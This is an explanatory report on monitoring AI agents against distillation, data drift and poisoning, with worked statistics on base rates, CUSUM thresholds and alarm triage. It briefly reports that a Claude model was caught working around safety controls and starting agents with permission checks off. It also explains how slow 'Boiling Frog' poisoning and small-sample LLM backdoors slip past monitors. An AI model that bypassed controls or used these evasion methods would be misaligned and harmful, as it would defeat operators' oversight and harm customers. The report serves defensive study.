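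Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up organisations, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Registering as a researcher is therefore not a good enough reason to exempt someone from monitoring.

Suppose a property company with 40 accounts at a bank changes its accounting software and asks the bank's agent for ten years of monthly statements. It requests all 4,800 in one night, in date order, using a program it has never used before. A thief with the company's password might do the same. A rule against showing customers other people's data wouldn't stop the thief, because all the statements belong to the account holder. The bank could phone the company on a number it already has, or ask for a second form of identification before releasing more than a few hundred statements.

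When the bank launches a savings account, 30,000 customers may ask about its interest rate on the same day. If the bank's app suggests a question for them to tap, thousands of these messages will be identical. The accounts are mostly years old, and the customers have separate devices and payment histories, which suggests that they aren't coordinating, even though the traffic looks like a coordinated campaign. The launch date explains the sudden rise, but it doesn't prove that all the traffic is innocent, since MiniMax's traffic also changed just after a product launch.

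### Why a pattern doesn't establish intent

A query pattern may be good evidence that one program sent thousands of messages, but it doesn't show what the program's owner will do with the replies. The same queries can also be acceptable or not depending on who sends them. AI companies routinely distil their own models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Chinese firms of abusing distillation, but the legal research group LawAI quotes him as calling its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, but a customer with permission could send the same prompts as one without it.

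The operator's response should therefore depend on how much other evidence it has. The bank could slow down an account, ask the customer to explain, or have staff examine payment details and devices before closing it. The US agencies recommend a less visible response to suspected distillation, subtly altering the model's answers to make them less useful for training. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that providers would do this without telling the user, and only when highly confident that a request was malicious.

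Secrecy makes it harder for a distiller to adapt, but also harder to correct a false alarm. A customer whose account is blocked can complain, while the researcher with the benchmark might publish scores that were too low and never find out why.

### Clio and the limits of aggregate analysis

To find patterns across accounts, an operator has to analyse many people's conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system Anthropic uses to do this without having staff read them all. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio groups summaries with similar embeddings into clusters, then a language model gives each cluster a title and description. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another check removes any whose description still contains private information. An analyst can see, for example, that many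 people asked for help with job applications, but not who they were.

Clio reproduced the known mix of topics in 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the bank could analyse a full day's sessions for about $49.

Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were coordinated and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't determine a user's intentions, and Anthropic doesn't close accounts based on a cluster alone.

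The privacy protections also remove evidence. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines ways to extract private information from Clio's results, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum cluster size. If a gang tried a new refund trick in 30 of the bank's sessions, that minimum would hide it. Lowering the minimum to ten would reveal the cluster, but it might expose ten customers who had all written about a rare illness in the same small town.

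When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the protections that make the general statistics anonymous, including the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. Staff can trace the results to individual accounts, so customers have to rely on Anthropic to control who sees them. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised people.

Operators face a similar trade-off when deciding how long to keep queries. Chen and colleagues store 256 numbers for each image instead of the image itself, partly because keeping users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. But a detector can't compare a new query with one that has been deleted. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, an attacker using the most effective disguise would need more than a year to produce one adversarial example without setting off an alarm.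 If the operator deleted queries after an hour, the same attack would take about four days.

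## Telling benign drift from data poisoning

When a monitor shows that the bank's data has changed, the bank still has to work out whether an attacker changed it. In May 2025, the NSA and five other security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave a simple rule for this in joint guidance on AI data security (NSA, 2025). A gradual change in a system is more likely to come from drift, while an abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to come from an attack. The agencies reason that drift usually begins with small losses of performance that build up, whereas attackers often want a large effect quickly.

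The bank needs to know whether it is seeing drift or poisoning because retraining, the usual fix for drift, makes poisoning worse. The same guidance recommends regularly retraining models on recent data. Suppose the bank retrains its agent every month on sessions that customers rated as helpful, and more and more of these sessions end in refunds to people who wrote "your app charged me twice". If a fault in the app really is charging people twice, the agent learns to handle a new problem. But if a gang has been using that sentence to get refunds it isn't owed, and rating every session as helpful, the agent learns to pay the gang.

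### How much a sudden change proves

The guidance lists a counterexample to its own rule among the causes of drift: a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would raise every distance by 61% overnight. It also mentions a merger, after which an AI system might wrongly flag employees' new patterns of data access as a security threat. The same could happen at the bank if a supplier started sending amounts in pence instead of pounds, or on the day the bank launched its new savings account.

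Even if attacks are abrupt more often than benign changes are, a sudden change is weak evidence of an attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of the shifts that the bank detects are malicious, and that 60% of malicious shifts and 20% of benign ones are abrupt. Out of 10,000 shifts, there would be:

| | Abrupt | Gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Benign | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |

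An abrupt shift has a 60/2,040, or about 3%, chance of being malicious, compared with 0.5% for a gradual shift. A bank that investigated only abrupt shifts would look into 33 harmless ones for every attack and still miss 40% of the attacks. On these figures, the agencies' rule holds only if "more likely" means more likely than before, rather than more likely than not.

The figures are invented, but speed would be a poor guide even if it separated the two kinds of shift much better. If 90% of malicious shifts and only 5% of benign ones were abrupt, an abrupt shift would still have just a 15% chance of being malicious. Attackers can also read the guidance and slow down. If that left only 20% of attacks abrupt, the same share as for benign shifts, speed would not help tell the two apart.

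### How a moving baseline absorbs slow change

A monitor may never raise an alarm about slow change in the first place. Many monitors update their baseline every day so that it keeps up with normal drift. A common method is a weighted average:

new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × today's value

If the measured value rises by r every day, it pulls ahead of the baseline at first. Each day, the trend adds r to the gap and the update closes 5% of it. The gap levels off when 5% of it equals r, which happens at 20r, or 20 days' worth of change.

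Suppose refunds normally follow 2% of the bank's sessions, and the monitor raises an alarm if today's share is more than one percentage point above the baseline. A jump to 6% in an afternoon sets off the alarm immediately. But if the share rises by 0.02 points a day, the gap never exceeds 0.4 points, and the share reaches 6% after 200 days without an alarm. This happens whether a gang is testing the agent's limits or customers are learning that they can dispute charges in the chat.

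The bank could keep a second baseline, frozen when it released the agent, which would raise an alarm after about 50 days. This would help the bank notice slow change but not explain it, because the frozen baseline would also raise alarms about harmless drift. After a year, most of its measurements might be out of range.

### Three weeks of junk traffic

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested slow poisoning on a monitor that checks internet traffic for denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a victim with traffic. The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in past traffic (four on Abilene, a US research network). It then subtracts the part of each new measurement that these patterns explain and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

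An attacker can exploit this by sending irregular amounts of junk traffic along one route through the network. Traffic on that route then varies more, so PCA includes the variation among its normal patterns. When the attacker later floods the same route, those patterns explain much of the flood, leaving only a small remainder.

Network traffic changes over time, so the monitor retrains every week on traffic that the previous version didn't flag. Rubinstein and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this schedule, called Boiling Frog. The attacker starts with a little junk traffic and adds more each week, so each version of the monitor trains on junk that the previous version didn't flag.

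Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the attacker increased the average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the monitor missed half of them after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. On the slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic. A single week of poisoning that raised average traffic by 10% increased the share of missed floods to 28%. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary of this work, reports that letting the monitor use more patterns didn't help.

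The slow attack requires someone to control an entry point to the network for weeks. The researchers tested it on simulated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same from week to week. They had six months of real measurements, but that traffic changed so much that the monitor didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They considered the simulation an easy case because the monitor didn't have to tell benign drift from poisoning, which they say such a system can't do. The experiment shows that slow poisoning can work, but not how well it would work amid real drift, which might hide the junk traffic or undo its effect.

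Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, looks for patterns using a measure of variation that a few extreme values can't change much. PCA uses the standard deviation, which is 1.1 for the daily volumes 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 but rises to 22 if an attacker changes the 12 to 60. ANTIDOTE uses the median distance from the median, which is 1 in both cases. It also sets the alarm threshold with medians. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that the two monitors performed similarly on clean data. Poisoning that added 10% to the traffic significantly degraded the PCA monitor but affected ANTIDOTE only slightly.

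Methods like ANTIDOTE give little weight to a minority of unusual data, and benign drift often starts as a minority too. If 5% of customers open a new kind of account, a baseline built on medians will hardly change, and their sessions will keep looking unusual until many more customers do the same. ANTIDOTE limits how far anyone can move the baseline, but it doesn't identify who is trying to move it.

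*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on what a poisoner can achieve against one type of detector, depending on how much of the data the poisoner controls. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of harmless-looking samples an attacker would need to make a detector accept a later attack. A bank could use such an estimate to decide how much of its training data to accept from any one customer or supplier.

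### Faking drift to force retraining

Some systems retrain automatically when a drift detector raises an alarm, which gives attackers a reason to fake drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two kinds of poisoning attack. An attacker can corrupt individual examples, such as by mislabelling them, or insert a group of similar false examples that looks like a genuine new pattern. Either kind can slow a system's adjustment to a real change, and a group of similar examples can also trigger retraining when nothing has changed. If people label unusual cases by hand, the false examples also waste their time.

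Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors can't tell real drift from fake, because they measure how different the new data is without examining its content. Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce recent examples. When the data changes, the reproductions get worse, and the detector looks for a trend in the errors. To resist poisoning, it limits how much extreme examples can alter the network and ignores input values that appear corrupted. Limiting the effect of extreme examples helped more against individual wrong labels, and ignoring suspect values helped more against groups of false examples.

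They compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, each with at least a million examples. The real streams included sensor readings and records of network intrusions. They added the poison themselves, either by changing the labels of 5% to 25% of examples at random or by inserting 10 to 100 false groups of 250 examples. Each detector triggered updates to the same kind of classifier, and they tracked the classifier's accuracy.

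As the share of wrong labels rose, classifiers that relied on the standard detectors often came close to random guessing. The false groups did even more damage. Just 100 of them, at most 2.5% of a stream, were enough to make the classifier do worse than random guessing, whichever of the five standard detectors it used. With the new detector, accuracy didn't fall sharply on any stream, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These accuracy results are a safer guide than the paper's overall robustness score. The score's formula gives the proportion of accuracy lost to poisoning, so lower scores should be better, but the paper treats higher ones as better.

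The researchers assume that poison makes up a small part of the data and tends to come in bursts, while real drift becomes more and more common. A patient attacker who adds a little more every week would violate the second assumption. The study also used random wrong labels, which are cruder than what a skilled attacker would use. It measured the classifier's accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the detector correctly identified a change as drift or poison.

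Human review doesn't necessarily keep poisoned data out of training. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a system in which a drift detector picks out unfamiliar programs, which people check before the system retrains on them. An attacker can get into the training data by submitting programs that look unfamiliar. The poisoned programs in the study were harmless and correctly labelled, so checking the labels would not have caught them. But adding more of them sometimes made the retrained drift detector treat the attacker's hidden mark as unusual, and fewer attacks succeeded.

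### 250 documents among millions

Some poisoning is too small for any drift test to detect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to find out how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

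Poisoning a model took more than 100 documents but no more than 250 at every model size tested. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A test that compares whole datasets has almost no chance of detecting such a small share. Suppose the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model came from 260 million documents, so that about one document in a million was poisoned. If an analyst compared a random sample of 100,000 documents with an older dataset, the chance that the sample contained any poisoned documents would be about 9%.

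Testing every document wouldn't help much either. In a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, changing one document in a million can't move the largest gap between the two datasets' cumulative distributions by more than 0.000001. With 260 million documents in each dataset, chance alone produces a gap above 0.00012 about 5% of the time, so the poison's largest possible effect is more than 100 times smaller than the test's threshold. A filter that examined documents one at a time could easily find several hundred random tokens in a row, but an attacker with a different aim could write documents that read normally.

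The result also casts doubt on the agencies' recommendation to add more clean data so that it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. This didn't work when Souly and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data. But in a separate experiment, training on clean data alone after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Dilution may work better against other kinds of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's general attitude towards a person or country, and found that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. This is probably because clean data counteracts a broad change in attitude but rarely contains a secret trigger. Their poison also survived filtering by a language model that they had told exactly what to look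 for.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They trained a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. If 250 sessions were enough to poison the bank's monthly retraining, an attacker would need to supply only about eight of the 100,000 sessions each day.

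The experiments leave important questions open. The largest model was small by current standards, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows. For the bank, though, poisoning may not require any training. A single false refund rule in the help articles could be enough, and it wouldn't change the statistics of customers' messages.

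### Where the data came from

The bank can learn more from the origin of a change than from its speed. The agencies recommend keeping a signed record, which people can add to but not alter, of where data came from and every change to it. If payments suddenly look 100 times larger, the record might show that they all come from one supplier whose latest release notes announce a switch to pence. If the agent starts quoting a 90-day refund window, it might show that someone edited the refund article at 3 a.m. from the account of an employee who was on holiday.

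The agencies also recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Altering even one character changes the code, so a hash can reveal a change far too small for a drift test to detect. Hashes are particularly useful when training data is a list of web addresses. Some of these addresses have expired, and an attacker can buy them and replace the content. The agencies say an attacker could gain control of enough data to poison one well-known image collection for as little as $60. If the people who made the list had recorded a hash for each item, anyone downloading the items later could discard those that had changed.

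A hash can't show that the original data was true. The agencies describe how an attacker could add false text to Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that it enters the official copy before volunteers remove it. The snapshot's hash would still match. A record of changes doesn't help either if the attacker has stolen an editor's password and works during office hours. A fraudster's messages to the bank's agent do come from a customer, so their provenance is correct even when their content is false.

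For data from customers, the bank can check whether a change comes from a few sources. Suppose complaints about one merchant rise from 200 a day to 600. If 380 of the extra 400 come from 15 accounts opened last week, someone is probably faking them. If the extra complaints come from 390 accounts, most of them years old, the merchant has probably made a billing error. An analyst can test whether a few accounts explain the drift by removing the largest contributors one at a time and measuring it again.

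The bank can compare this evidence with speed by dividing how often each sign appears in poisonings by how often it appears in benign shifts. For abruptness, the earlier figures give 60%/20%, or 3. If 70% of poisonings but only 5% of benign shifts come mainly from a few new accounts, the ratio for that sign is 14, and it alone raises the probability of poisoning from 1% to 12%. But a determined attacker can spread the work across many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns that used about 24,000. Legitimate data feeds can also have a single source, so concentration is much weaker evidence of poisoning when the change comes from a supplier.

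### What the data does to the agent

The bank can also measure how new data affects the agent. Before each release, it can retrain a copy of the agent on the new data and run it on a fixed set of test cases. Staff must have verified the right answers to these cases, and the cases must be stored where nobody can add to them or train on them. If customers have only started asking different questions, the score shouldn't change. If the copy does worse on refunds, it has learned something from the new data that contradicts the verified answers. A change of policy could have the same effect, but staff can check the policy.

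Suppose the score falls in half of poisonings and 5% of benign shifts, which makes a fall 10 times as likely under poisoning. If the change also comes from a few new accounts, the probability of poisoning rises to about 59%. That figure depends on the two signs being independent, and they may well not be, since a careless attacker would tend to produce both and a careful one neither.

A good score is much less informative than a bad one. The test set would detect a change that affected ordinary refunds, but probably not one that affected only customers who mentioned a particular hotel in Lisbon. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues trained behaved normally without the trigger, so a test set without it wouldn't have exposed them. Some backdoors can escape every efficient inspection.

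Staff can also relabel some of the new data without seeing the existing labels. Suppose they normally disagree with 2% of the "helpful" ratings because the agent gave a wrong answer. If they disagree with 30 out of 300 in a suspicious batch, something is wrong with the ratings, though the cause may be a fault in the rating button rather than an attack. The bank should sample from the sources it suspects. If 250 of the month's 3 million sessions were poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 22% chance of including any of them. Relabelling also can't detect poisoned data whose labels are correct, like the programs in the malware study.

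The most direct test is to retrain with and without the suspect data and compare the results. The bank would need some recent disputes whose outcomes it had confirmed independently, for example from merchants' records. The results might look like this:

| Training data | Accuracy on fixed tests | Accuracy on recent confirmed disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 97% | 91% |
| Old data and all new data | 92% | 90% |
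| Old data and new data, without the suspect accounts | 97% | 96% |

The agent trained only on old data does badly on recent disputes, so there has been some real drift. Most of the new data corrects for it, but the data from the suspect accounts does harm. If those accounts had reported a genuine new problem, leaving out their data should have lowered the score on recent disputes. Small differences in score would prove little, because training twice on the same data can give slightly different agents.

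This comparison works only if the bank already suspects a particular part of the data, and it could miss a hidden trigger just as the fixed tests do. It also requires an extra round of training for each group of accounts the bank wants to examine. The comparison takes much less work for help articles, because the bank can remove a suspect article, replay a few hundred recorded sessions and compare the answers on the same day.

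### Retraining while the cause is unknown

The bank can hold back only the suspect accounts' sessions, retrain on the rest of the new data, and add those sessions later if the investigation clears them. If the refund window has changed, staff can correct the help article, so the agent doesn't have to learn the new rule from customers' sessions.

Holding data back does harm when the change turns out to be real. If the extra complaints about double charges are genuine, the agent will keep mishandling them until the bank finishes its investigation. The first customers affected may also have the most suspicious-looking sessions, because few others have the problem yet.

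If the bank concludes that an attacker has poisoned the agent, going back to last month's version may not be enough, because in a slow attack like Boiling Frog that version also learned from poisoned data. The bank has to return to the last version it trained before the attacker's first contribution, which it can do only if it kept its old versions and a record of which data went into each one.

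## False alarms and where to set the threshold

The bank spends money each time it responds to an alarm by holding back training data, phoning a customer or reading a trace, even if the alarm is false. Hostile sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor will usually raise far more false alarms than true ones. The bank has to decide how suspicious a session must look before the monitor flags it, and what to do about flagged sessions.

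### A thousand false alarms for ten true ones

The share of alarms that are true, called the precision, depends on three numbers. The base rate b is the share of all sessions that are hostile. The detection rate d is the share of hostile sessions that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The precision is then

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

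Suppose 10 of the bank's 100,000 daily sessions are hostile, and the monitor flags 99% of the hostile sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

Only about 10 of the 1,010 alarms are true, so precision is about 1%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its current level. Changing the detection rate affects precision much less. If the monitor caught only 70% of hostile sessions, precision would fall from 0.98% to 0.70%.

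When a condition is rare, most positive results can be wrong even if the test is 99% accurate. People often overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion record would have a precision of 66%, meaning that 66% of its alarms would be real. If it missed 30% of the intrusion records, its precision would be 58%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion record.

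The anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for this network. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the required rate. Axelsson acknowledges that the number of intrusions was an assumption, and the required rate changes with that number.

Benchmarks can hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. When Kekatos and colleagues tested their five approval rules on recordings of GPT-4o, 97% of the alarms were true, but only because the recordings included about 16 successful attacks for every harmless run. At the bank, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 29,300 false alarms a day and 7 true ones.

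Companies rarely publish real base rates. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its internal monitoring had caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The bank's invented rate of 1 in 10,000 equals that upper limit. Anthropic's figure excludes anything its monitoring missed.

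### Moving the threshold

A statistical monitor usually gives each session a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks. Suppose the scores of harmless and hostile sessions follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give 99% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The bank could then choose among these settings:

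| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Hostile sessions caught, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.4 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8.2 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 6.5 | 87% |

Moving from the first row of the table to the second is worthwhile, because the bank avoids 900 false alarms a day and misses only one more attack every two days. Moving to the last row avoids just nine more false alarms a day, while the bank misses almost two more attacks.

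Real scores are seldom this regular. A few honest customers do very strange things, such as requesting ten years of statements in one night, and may score higher than most fraudsters. To get down to ten false alarms a day, the bank might then have to raise the threshold so far that it missed nearly every attack.

### Fewer false alarms, slower detection

For a monitor that tracks daily totals, raising the threshold delays detection. The CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until their sum passes a limit, is the best-studied case. Engineers usually set its allowance for ordinary variation to half a standard deviation and its limit to 4 or 5 standard deviations. Knoth, in *xcusum.arl*, the manual page for a statistical program, reproduces results from 1982 for a limit of 4. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives them for a limit of 5. Both describe a two-sided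 CUSUM, which watches for rises and falls. With one observation a day, the averages are:

| | Limit of 4 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between false alarms | 168 days | 465 days |
| Delay in finding a shift of half a standard deviation | 27 days | 38 days |
| Delay in finding a shift of one standard deviation | 8.4 days | 10.4 days |
| Delay in finding a shift of two standard deviations | 3.3 days | 4.0 days |

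The higher limit makes false alarms almost three times rarer but delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by two more days. That may not be a good trade for the bank. In its daily sample of 500 marked sessions, one standard deviation is about 3 mistakes. A rise of that size means roughly 600 extra mistakes a day across all 100,000 sessions, so the higher limit lets through about 1,200 more mistakes each time such a shift occurs.

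In return, the higher limit saves the bank one or two false alarms a year. If a mistake costs £5, a false alarm wastes £1,000 of staff time and a real shift happens once a year, the lower limit is cheaper, but the higher limit would be cheaper if real shifts happened only once a decade.

The run lengths are averages, and a false alarm can come much sooner. Even with a limit of 5, the chance of one in the first month is about 6%. The calculations also assume that the operator knows the normal level and its standard deviation exactly, which the makers of the statistics program SigmaXL warn is unlikely. According to the 1982 results, if the true normal level is a quarter of a standard deviation (less than one mistake a day) away from the bank's estimate, a limit of 4 produces a false alarm every 74 days on average instead of every 168.

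Just after repairing a fault, the bank can start the sum at half the limit instead of zero to find out sooner if the repair failed. With a limit of 5, the CUSUM then detects a remaining shift of one standard deviation in 6.4 days on average instead of 10.4. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

A simpler rule raises an alarm whenever a day's value is more than three standard deviations from normal, and gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. It takes 44 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It detects a shift of three in 2.0 days on average, compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM, so operators often run the two together.

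*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied the CUSUM to a model that looks for breast cancer. The CUSUM tracked the share of scans that the model called negative, so it didn't need a doctor's diagnosis for each scan. It detected a sudden shift of 1.5 standard deviations in that share within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that takes the false-alarm rate an operator can accept, chooses the CUSUM's settings to match and estimates the resulting detection delay. A hospital can therefore check whether the delay is tolerable before it starts monitoring.

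### Two hundred tests a day

A bank would monitor many things at once, such as refunds, message lengths and records read, each for several kinds of query. Suppose it runs 200 independent tests every day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. It would average 200 × 0.01, or two, false alarms a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

The tests would not be independent, because a public holiday might change message lengths, refunds and a dozen other measures at once. The average would still be two alarms a day, but they would come in bursts, with thirty on the holiday and then perhaps none for a fortnight. Staff might take a burst as stronger evidence of a real problem than it is.

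To keep the chance of any false alarm to about 1% a day, the bank could allow each test only a 0.005% chance. A measure would then have to rise by 3.9 standard deviations instead of 2.3 to trigger an alarm, so the bank would miss many real changes.

A less drastic method, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. For each test, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme. She then ranks the 200 results from smallest p-value to largest. To limit the false share to 10%, she finds the last result whose p-value is no more than 0.0005 times its rank, and flags it and every result before it. If a faulty release disturbed 20 measures and gave each a p-value just below 0.01, she would flag all 20, because 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01, whereas a fixed cut-off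 of 0.0005 for every test would miss them.

Buying more monitoring products, like adding tests, can increase the number of alerts. In a 2022 survey that Security Magazine reported, organisations with ten or more cloud security tools were 67% more likely to receive over 1,000 alerts a day than those with five or fewer. Some of that difference may be because large organisations have both more tools and more to monitor.

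### When an alarm is worth investigating

An alarm is worth acting on if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is true, L is the loss if the bank ignores a true alarm and C is the cost of responding. Suppose a successful fraud costs the bank £400. An alarm with a 1% chance of being true then represents an expected loss of £4. Sending a code to the customer's registered phone costs perhaps 10p, including a little annoyance, so the bank should do it. Having someone read the trace for ten minutes costs £5, so it isn't worthwhile.

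The daily totals lead to the same answer. Reviewing all 1,010 alarms would cost £5,050 and prevent at most £3,960 of fraud, while sending a code for each alarm would cost £101.

This comparison uses the average alarm, but the threshold should depend on the least suspicious sessions the bank would flag. With the bell curves above, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 900 false alarms a day and catches one more attack every two days on average. Each extra alarm has about a 0.05% chance of being a real attack and an expected loss of 22p, which justifies sending a code but not a staff review. Raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.1% adds alarms that are real attacks about 1.3% of the time. Their expected loss is about £5 each, the cost of a review. The bank should therefore have staff review roughly the most suspicious 0.1% of sessions and use codes for the rest of the top 1%.

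The rule assumes that the response would prevent the whole loss. A fraudster who has stolen the customer's phone will also receive the code, so if half of all fraudsters have the phone, the bank should count only half the loss. The cost also includes harm to honest customers. Freezing an account may cost the bank almost nothing but leave a customer unable to pay for a hotel room.

The rule is little help when the possible loss is enormous. If missing a harmful request could cause £10 billion of damage and blocking a harmless one costs £1, the operator should block any request with more than a one in 10 billion chance of being harmful. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the decision depends on how cautious the operator wants to be.

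### The people who read the alarms

Reviewing a day's 1,010 alarms at ten minutes each would take 168 hours, the full working time of 24 people, and would uncover about ten attacks.

People may also stop taking alarms seriously long before they run out of time. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but concludes from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants that most would already have lost faith in a device if half of its alarms were false. If so, even the bank's target of 50% precision is too low. Attackers can exploit this loss of trust. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

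Sommer and Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), examined why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors that did well in research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising familiar things than at finding new ones, and that errors have serious consequences in security. A bad book recommendation does a shop little harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may be a disaster. They also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that something is unusual and explaining what an analyst should do about it. Normal traffic also varies enormously, and researchers have little realistic data for testing. All of these problems apply to the bank's agent, although a language model that can read and explain a trace may narrow the semantic gap.

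Many alarms that analysts call false are correct matches to a rule, but the behaviour behind them is legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed security analysts for *99% False Positives*, and the analysts attributed most of their false alarms to this. An example would be the bank customer who had a good reason to ask for two years of payments. The monitor would have counted 212 records correctly, so a more accurate counter wouldn't help. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured average. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend alarms that analysts can interpret, and expect such alarms to reduce burnout and improve decisions. In the 2022 cloud security survey, 62% of respondents said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff leaving.

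Reviewers make mistakes as well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from that centre. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was true in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification. If the bank's reviewers were right 83% of the time about both true and false alarms, they would dismiss about two of the ten true alarms each day and uphold 170 false ones. Fewer than 5% of the alarms they upheld would come from hostile sessions. The study's sample was small, and the bank's reviewers might do better with clearer evidence.

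Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated monitoring and human checking among the field's open questions.

### Cheaper ways to handle alarms

The bank can send fewer alarms to its staff by checking sessions in stages. Suppose a second monitor, also with 99% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, examines only the 1,010 flagged sessions. If its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, about ten true alarms and ten false ones remain. This raises the precision to 50%, but the bank misses one more attack every ten days. Two monitors will often wrongly flag the same honest customer, however. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 500 remain. The second monitor should therefore use different evidence, such as the customer's device or payment history, rather than the same trace.

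Waiting can provide the extra evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait before responding. The bank can reasonably wait when someone is reading help articles at an odd hour, but not when someone has just requested a £500 refund.

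Grouping alarms helps when many have the same cause. If a broken search tool makes the agent read too many records in 300 sessions, staff need to diagnose it only once. A Stanford lecture that cites Sommer and Paxson recommends narrowing what the detector looks for, processing alerts after they are raised, and giving analysts background information so they can inspect alerts faster. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should study false alarms as closely as true ones, which would help to find shared causes. A thief whose session resembles the 300 faulty ones may be missed when they are grouped together, so staff should still read a few sessions from each group, especially any that ended in a payment.

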